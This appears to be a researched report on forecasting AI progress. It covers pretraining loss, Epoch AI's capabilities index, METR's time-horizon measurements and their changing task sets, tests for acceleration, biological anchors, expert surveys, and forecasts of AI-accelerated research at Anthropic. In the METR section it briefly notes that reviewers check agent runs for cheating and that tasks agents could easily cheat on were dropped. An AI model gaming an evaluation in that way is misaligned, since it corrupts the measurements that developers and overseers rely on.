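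METR's hypothesis about why benchmark scores did not rise faster in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell faster, relies on this point. According to Techkoll, it also assumes that the balance between better prediction and better use of long outputs has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. This fits the account in Don't Worry About the Vase, which attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as an exception. If better prediction then became the main source of progress, scores could have kept rising at a similar pace. Testing this would require scores for the same models with strict limits on output length.

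Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit. This is consistent with Barnett and Besiroglu's decision to treat their compute requirement as an upper bound, because post-training may produce the same ability from a model with a higher loss. The lower limit holds only if the training text covers the skill, as the C4 models show, and developers do enough post-training to bring the skill out.

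Predicting scores from pretraining compute does not avoid the problem, because post-training can raise scores without more pretraining compute. Outsiders also have trouble finding out how much compute a company used. Faisal reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is far below outside estimates. Someone who fitted scores to those estimates would have overestimated how much compute Anthropic needed for a given ability.

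### How fast ability improves at a constant loss

The relation between loss and ability also changes over time, as post-training and other methods improve. Ivanov's comparison of 19 open reasoning models, which left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large to run, measures how quickly. It uses the formula

ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The constant c, the yearly improvement at equal loss, is 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9), so the ratio of c to their yearly gain is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%).

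The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. Restricting the sample to one developer could change the estimate noticeably, but 52% stayed within the error bars of every alternative Ivanov tried. Nineteen models is a small sample for separating the effect of loss from the effect of time, since newer models tend to have lower losses. The constant c also includes everything that improved over time without lowering the loss, such as better reinforcement learning, training on the outputs of stronger models and practice on test-like problems.

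The share of progress that comes from post-training depends on how fast the loss is falling, so it won't always be 52%. In this sample, 6.9 of the 13.3 points a year came at constant loss, which leaves 6.4 points to associate with falling loss. (The split is approximate, because one figure comes from all 19 models and the other from the record-setters.) If the loss had fallen twice as fast with the same progress in post-training, the total would have been 19.7 points a year, and the share at constant loss would have been 35%. If the loss had not fallen at all, the share would have been 100%. OpenAI came close to this between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the share for its models probably changed a great deal in 2026.

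Kaplan's figures suggest that closed models have sometimes improved much faster at equal loss. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 eleven months later, with a gain of 22 points between them, or about 24 a year. The three Claude Sonnet models gained 10 points in eight months, or about 15 a year. These are only two comparisons, and both cover the period in which developers introduced reasoning models. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the gain from introducing them. A similar change could produce another jump that an average of 6.9 points a year would not predict.

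The relation between loss and ability changes over time. If scores at a given loss keep rising by 6.9 points a year, a model released three years from now would score about 21 points higher than a current model with the same loss, nearly the difference between GPT-4o and o3. A forecaster who predicted the later model's loss perfectly but used today's relation between loss and scores would underestimate its score by about 21 points.

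### Whether anyone can match losses to abilities in advance

Pachocki and Yudkowsky can both be right, Pachocki that new abilities reliably follow as the loss falls, and Yudkowsky that nobody predicted which ones would appear at which loss. OpenAI's record supports a rough order, in which models with much lower losses can do things that earlier ones could not. It isn't evidence that anyone could have worked out in 2023 that a loss of 0.76 would bring new results on open mathematical problems. The order also has exceptions, such as o3, which could do much more than GPT-4o at practically the same loss. Pachocki can answer that the shared base model already contained the ability and that reinforcement learning only brought it out. That would preserve his view but make loss less useful for forecasting, because loss would then measure a potential that nobody can observe until someone finds the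 right post-training.

Forecasters could test the idea on an OpenAI model in the expected range of 0.68 to 0.70. Before OpenAI trains it, they could choose tasks that no current model can do, state how much post-training and output length they will allow, and publish the loss at which they expect success. They would need to do this in advance because explanations written after the results can't establish that loss is useful for predicting new abilities. Others could predict success on the same tasks from release dates or benchmark trends. If the predictions from loss were more accurate, that would show that loss is a useful guide to new abilities.

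## Trends in combined benchmark scores and in task length

Benchmarks measure ability directly, so forecasters who use benchmark trends don't have to infer ability from loss. Models soon reach the top score on any single benchmark, so forecasters mostly extrapolate two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Both measures include gains from post-training, which pretraining loss doesn't capture.

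### How the ECI puts old and new models on one scale

Few tests are useful for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because the older model scores close to zero on the harder tests and the newer one scores close to 100% on the easier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links the two through models released in between. It uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together.

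Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index of this type:

chance of success = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question or test, and a is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

The following made-up example uses two tests, both with a = 1, and three models.

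| Model | Score on the older test | Score on the newer test | Ability, θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 5 |

If the older test's difficulty is set at 0, the old model's score of 50% gives it an ability of 0, and the middle model's 88% gives it an ability of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The middle model gets 12% on the newer test, so that test's difficulty is 2 units above the model's ability, at 4. The new model gets 73% on the newer test, so its ability is 1 unit above that test's difficulty, at 5. The formula also predicts the missing scores, which are about 2% for the old model on the newer test and about 99% for the new model on the older one.

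The formula depends only on differences in ability, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, which republishes the index. If these were the old and new models in the example, one unit of ability would equal four points and the middle model would score 138.

In the example, the comparison between the old and new models depends entirely on the middle model. If it had scored 18% on the newer test, that test's estimated difficulty would be 3.5 instead of 4, and the new model's estimated ability would be 4.5 instead of 5. The real index connects models through many more scores, because Epoch AI uses more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. Epoch AI also refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can change earlier scores by a few points.

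### Scores and yearly rates

The table shows some of the models that set records on the index, from the version that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
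| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026. The previous record was 169, for GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI has divided the record scores in two ways and published yearly gains that seem to disagree. Using data up to December 2025, it divided the scores by date and reported gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In its September 2026 analysis, it divided them by type of model and reported gains of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

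The slower rates differ mainly because they cover different periods. The earlier analysis goes back to December 2021, when Google's GLaM had the best score, about 109, so it includes a 17-point rise in the 15 months before GPT-4. The September analysis starts with GPT-4 and so leaves out scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI warned are very uncertain.

The faster rates differ because of a jump in September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The fitted line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for other models that month. In the September analysis, this gap is a one-off gain, but a single line that starts in April 2024 includes it in the slope. The trend in the September analysis rose from 129.9 in April 2024 to 155.2 in mid-December 2025, or 15 points a year, so the two analyses are consistent. For a forecaster who expects no further such jump, 14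 points a year is the better rate to use.

The next table shows extrapolations of the index from the scores available in September 2026. Each one extends the straight line from the model named in that row to Claude Fable 5.

| First model in the trend | Points per year | Projection for November 9, 2026 | Projection for January 1, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 11.2 | 167 | 180 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 16.1 | 169 | 188 |
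| o1-mini (September 2024) | 14.9 | 169 | 186 |

Starting the trend at GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4, 13 months later, changes the projection for 2028 by 8 points, or about half a year of progress. The best score hardly rose between those two models, so including that period makes the trend much flatter.

All three lines were too low for November. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 and scored 174. Epoch AI's own line, fitted to all the record-setting reasoning models, gave about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. The new score was at the top of that interval and about five months ahead of the trend. This comparison is approximate because Epoch AI may have refitted the index since then.

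### How METR measures the time horizon

The ECI shows that one model is more able than another, but a score of 174 does not describe any particular piece of work. METR's measure has a more familiar unit. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the reason for using task length is that AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills that single steps require. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

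1. Skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR times them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people took 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task's length is 60 minutes.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The time that the agent takes doesn't count.
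3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success as a function of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and α and β are fitted for each model. Every doubling of the length lowers the log-odds of success by β. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

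If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, with t in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. The same curve gives a 78% chance of success on a 30-minute task and 24% on an eight-hour task. The 80% horizon, where the log-odds equal ln 4, is only 26 minutes. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore be fairly unreliable on one-hour tasks.

The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that differ greatly. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at the time as 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. The people METR timed did not know the projects beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

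### Doubling times and the changes to the task set

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Later estimates show faster growth, partly because they include newer models and partly because they use new tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, an agent could easily cheat or the scoring was faulty. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 of the original 33 models.

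| Trend starts in | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The trend from 2019 uses the old estimates for models from before 2023.)

The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Because the GPT-4 models are older, these changes make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions of the task set measure slightly different things.

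Even with one set of tasks, the doubling time of task length depends on the period measured. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) uses the original tasks and puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update for the last quarter of 2026, gives about 3.6 months. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier sets.

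The following extrapolation starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. A working month is 167 hours, about 31 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about five times to reach it.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 3.6× | 22 hours | July 2028 |
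| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 6.9× | 45 hours | September 2027 |
| 3.6 months (late 2026 update) | 10× | 68 hours | May 2027 |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 17× | about 120 hours | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the date by 17 months. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less but is still large. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. That is about two doublings, or nine months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. In March 2026, after publishing the estimates used here, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure.

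### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A forecaster who starts the trend in 2024 assumes that progress really became faster around then. Record scores are noisy, and anyone who looks for a bend in a short series can usually find one. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this by asking which type of curve would have predicted later results best. It compared eight:

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
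| Linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | one line with at most one bend | A change of pace at a date that the data determine |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
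| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite ability at a finite date |

Epoch AI applied them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark. Because METR's measure is logarithmic, a straight line means a constant doubling time, and any upward bend means the doubling time is shrinking.

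Epoch AI compared the curves using cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted everything that came later and recorded the errors, then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process until the end of the series. The main criterion, chosen beforehand, was the error on predictions up to six months ahead. To test the ranking, Epoch AI also left out single observations, or blocks of them, and checked whether a different curve came first. The broad conclusions stayed the same across four ways of preparing the data, which included using only record-setting models and using all the main releases of three companies.

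Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the reasoning split predicted best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then a pace two to three times that of other models. But on each measure, several other accelerating curves predicted about as well. The choice of curve makes little difference to a forecast six months ahead but a very large difference over five years, because some of the curves bend only slightly and the hyperbolic one reaches infinity.

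WeirdML V2 was the only measure for which a single straight line fitted best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, so the new methods may have helped less. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

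The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Developers introduced reasoning models, expanded reinforcement learning and began using more compute to answer questions within the same few months, and the test cannot separate the effects of these changes. In Epoch AI's later scores, progress among the best non-reasoning models also sped up. Their top score rose 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, and then 10 points in less than eleven months. This suggests that reasoning was not the only cause, though the evidence is weak because the uncertainty intervals around these scores are several points wide. Another cause would also explain why the analysis by date placed the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

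The best-fitting curve would not have helped anyone forecast the acceleration, because in mid-2024 there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

### Whether the scales have a natural unit

To say that progress has doubled in speed, one needs a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no such scale exists for AI. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

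The ECI of the best models has risen along a straight line since late 2024, while their time horizon has grown exponentially, but this difference in shape depends on the scale used. Plotting 2^(ECI/7) instead of the ECI would give an exponential curve that doubles every six months at the current pace, and plotting the logarithm of the time horizon gives a roughly straight line. A change of scale can even remove the acceleration in the ECI. If each point above about 137 counted as 0.43 of a point, the reasoning models' pace of 14 points a year would become 6, the same as the pace before them. The logistic formula fixes the spacing of the ECI, but the formula is itself an assumption.

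The objection is stronger against claims about the speed of progress than against forecasts of dates. To forecast a date, a forecaster needs only a scale on which past progress followed a simple pattern, and can check each month whether the pattern continues. Stretching the scale also doesn't change how models released at the same time rank against each other. But the forecaster can't tell how important a ten-point gain is from its size alone.

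The objection also seems to apply to METR's measure, even though an hour of work means something outside the test, because equal ratios of working time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve shared by all the models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally difficult for AI, and it is close to a straight line elsewhere. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

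GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, near the bottom of the flat stretch, so the stretch may explain some of the speed of trends that start in 2023. But growth stayed fast above it. Between February and November 2025, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, doubling every 113 days, which is close to METR's latest rate. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

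### Tests chosen in response to models

Evaluators replace tests that models have mastered with harder ones, and developers train their models in the skills that popular tests measure. Both practices can change the measured trend. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time for task length since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed. METR acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, but it considered the new set better overall. The new estimate lies within the uncertainty of the old one.

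The ECI depends less on any one test because it combines so many. Combining tests helps less if developers improve a whole family of skills at once. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that showed acceleration mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check, and the result on WeirdML V2 suggests that it may not even extend to all programming.

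### Too few long tasks

By February 2026, METR described its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. With so few failures on long tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. From May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

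The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the time horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

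These findings are compatible because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend earlier or later without changing the doubling time. A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, which is a shift of a little over four months at the latest rate. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

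METR's late 2026 update responds to the shortage by adding much longer tasks, but Cotra questions whether very long tasks still measure the same thing. One person has to hold a whole one-hour debugging problem in mind, whereas a project that takes months can usually be divided among several people. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size by dividing them up, and a one-year horizon would then not be much harder to reach than a two-week one. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months, and the people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead.

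### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks graded it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that no model scored above 30% on the messiest half of the original tasks.

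METR's late 2026 time horizon update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's trend can be informative even if its time horizon estimates are too high. When METR estimated time horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential growth from different starting points. If time horizons for messy work follow the same pattern, they lag behind by a fixed number of doublings, and a forecaster can allow for the delay.

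Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. He compared them with time horizons that forecasters had estimated from ECI scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the factor stayed at 33, which is about five doublings, horizons on real work would trail the trend by 18 months at the latest rate. But Naam also reports that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay will lengthen, and a fixed correction will not turn a forecast for METR's tasks into one for ordinary research work.

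## How these methods compare with other forecasts of transformative AI

Other forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are based on how much computation brains do, how long researchers have worked on AI, what experts think, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The table compares these methods with those that use loss and benchmark trends.

| Method | What forecasters measure | What they must guess | Event | Published result | Early checks |
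|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | Loss, and growth in effective compute | Slowdown factor, required length of text | Transformative AI | Median 2029 (March 2024) | Some, at current scale |
| Loss of frontier models | Loss on private code | Which abilities appear at which loss | "Transformative capabilities" | No median; effects on AI research possible from 2027 (November 2026) | Yes, if forecasters name the abilities first |
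| Benchmark trends | ECI, time horizon | What score or task length would be transformative | A score or task length | One-month tasks between February 2027 and July 2028 (from 2026 doubling times) | Yes, within months |
| Biological anchors | Computation in brains and evolution, growth in effective compute | Which biological quantity resembles AI training | Transformative AI | Median around 2050 (2020) | Only for growth in effective compute |
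| Elapsed effort | Years or amount of research so far | Chance of success when research began | AI that can do virtually any cognitive task | 8% by 2036 (2021) | Almost none |
| Expert survey | Researchers' opinions | How well the researchers forecast | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Median 2047 (2023) | Only on questions about nearer milestones |
| AI-accelerated research | Pace of progress, AI's help to researchers | Strength of feedback and bottlenecks | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 (November 2026) | Yes, within months |

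The dates refer to different events, so 2027 and 2047 conflict less than they seem to. A system could replace an AI company's researchers and still be unable to do laboratory work or run a warehouse, so it could reach the milestone in the last row long before it met the survey's definition. Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effects on the world, which could come years after a suitable system exists.

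### Compute requirements from biology

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI in six ways, each with a biological comparison, or anchor:

- **Lifetime:** the computation that a human brain does between birth and adulthood. At 10^15 operations a second for about 10^9 seconds (32 years), this is 10^24 FLOP.
- **Evolution:** the computation in all the nervous systems from which human brains evolved, about 10^41 FLOP.
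- **Genome:** the compute needed to train a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- **Three neural network anchors:** the compute needed to train a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in how long the network must act before it gets useful feedback: seconds or minutes, hours or days, or months or years. Waiting a thousand times longer for feedback takes a thousand times the compute.

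Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution for the requirement.

The Direct Approach gets its requirement from the statistics of text instead of biology, and treats it as an upper bound. Both methods then turn a requirement into a date in the same way. While growth is steady,

years to wait ≈ log₁₀(requirement / current effective compute) / (orders of magnitude gained per year).

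A requirement of 2.8 × 10^32 FLOP would be met in 7.4 years, based on the earlier 2023 figures for the Direct Approach (2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, growing by 0.95 orders of magnitude a year). Evolution's 10^41 FLOP would take 16 years at the same growth rate, or much longer once spending levels off. If a forecaster misjudges growth in effective compute, both methods give the wrong date, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

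Barnett and Besiroglu criticized the biological anchors for having many free variables and for giving requirements that span more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their own range is about as wide. If the slowdown factor and the required length vary independently, as in their program, the middle 90% of requirements spans about 23 orders of magnitude with the published scaling law and about 20 with the refitted one. Both figures are from before the correction for the absence of transformative AI so far. The Direct Approach has fewer inputs, but it raises their ratio to a power of about six, which greatly magnifies uncertainty in them.

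### Whether the Direct Approach is easier to test

Barnett and Besiroglu also argued that biological anchors are hard to test because they usually give no forecasts for milestones before human-level AI. The Direct Approach predicts how much text a judge needs to recognize any model, including existing ones. For example, under the refitted scaling law, a judge 50 times slower than an ideal one should need about 560 tokens to recognize Chinchilla.

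Testing the method would require experiments of this kind on at least two models, because researchers would use the first result to set the slowdown factor. Under the same law, a second model trained with 50 times more compute than the first should take about twice as much text to recognize. The detection studies described earlier suggest that this prediction could fail, because the slowdown factor is not constant.

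The Direct Approach is easier to test than biological anchors, though not in the part that matters most to its forecast date. Besiroglu and colleagues were able to check the scaling law's constants against training runs and correct them, while no comparable experiment could show that evolution's computation is the wrong anchor. But the compute requirement depends heavily on a guess about the length of text that transformative work requires, and nobody can check that guess until AI systems come close to doing such work.

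### Elapsed effort and expert opinion

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked in 2021 what someone should expect who knew only how long people had been trying to build general AI. The method treats each year as a trial that can succeed or fail. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, then after n failed years

chance of success next year = 1/(300 + n).

Counting each year since the field was founded in 1956 as a failure gives 64 failures by the end of 2020. The formula then gives a 4% chance of success by the end of 2036. Davidson also counted researchers' work or growth in compute instead of calendar years. These versions give higher probabilities because research effort and compute have grown quickly. His central estimate was 8%.

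The starting chance of 1 in 300 is a judgment based on other ambitious research goals, and early results can do little to test it. The method also ignores progress in what models can do. At the end of 2026, the calendar version gives only a 2.6% chance by 2036, because it counts six more years as failures. The method is useful mainly as a starting point to combine with other evidence.

Surveys let experts weigh all the evidence, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky discusses a survey of 352 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017. Some researchers were asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was about 2061. Others were asked when all occupations could be fully automated, and their median was about 2138, although machines that can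 do every task could presumably do every job. The median for automating AI research was about 2104, even though AI research is one of the tasks. Karnofsky took these inconsistencies as a sign that the respondents had not thought very hard about the questions.

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median forecast for when AI could do every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Their median for full automation of labour was more than 60 years after 2047. The difference due to wording was thus several times larger than the change between the two surveys, even though ChatGPT was released in that interval.

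Karnofsky also doubted that anyone could extrapolate AI capabilities, because experts could not agree on a scale. He had seen one researcher call a result huge and another call the same result minor. The ECI now provides a scale, but forecasters still have to decide which score would correspond to transformative AI.

### Models of AI-accelerated research

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model accounts for how AI contributes to its own development. It starts with the automation of coding, then adds that of research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

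The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this milestone requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and that forecasters disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. They therefore came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles and extrapolate that trend. An uplift of 1.5, for instance, becomes 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three.

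These forecasts have changed considerably. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was their single most likely year, though their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August 2026, he gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, the group moved its forecasts earlier again, mainly because of what METR found at Anthropic.

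### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

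METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the gap. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

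METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI working on its own could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders can examine the benchmark scores but not the reasons for the 80%. Anthropic redacted evidence including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. According to METR, it did so to avoid speeding up other developers. METR and Anthropic's researchers had access to this evidence but were very unsure how to interpret it, because much of it had several plausible readings. This is the least certain part of the assessment, though it matters most for predicting further acceleration, and readers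 have to take METR's judgment of it on trust.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

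### The November 2026 forecast

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds it up by a factor of about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrived at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

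They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several simpler calculations informed the forecast.

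| Quantity or model | Date for replacing the best AI researchers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration |
| Staff estimates of their own uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate the uplift |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration |
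| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI helped a year ago |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | Median February 2027 | Relies on runs that the model had considered unlikely |

Nearly all of these results draw on data about Anthropic, so they are not independent. The automation data come from measurements that the company began publishing in 2026. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the September figure. Anthropic itself decides what counts as leading.

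The forecast in the last row needs particular care because its model gave the observed speed-up a chance of less than 4%. The model may therefore have the wrong structure, and keeping only the runs that match one observation does not correct that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but could not reach a firm conclusion. The forecast became later when it was conditioned on AI giving only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. The model can be tested much sooner than biological anchors, though, and it failed a test within three months.

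### Why feedback breaks a simple extrapolation

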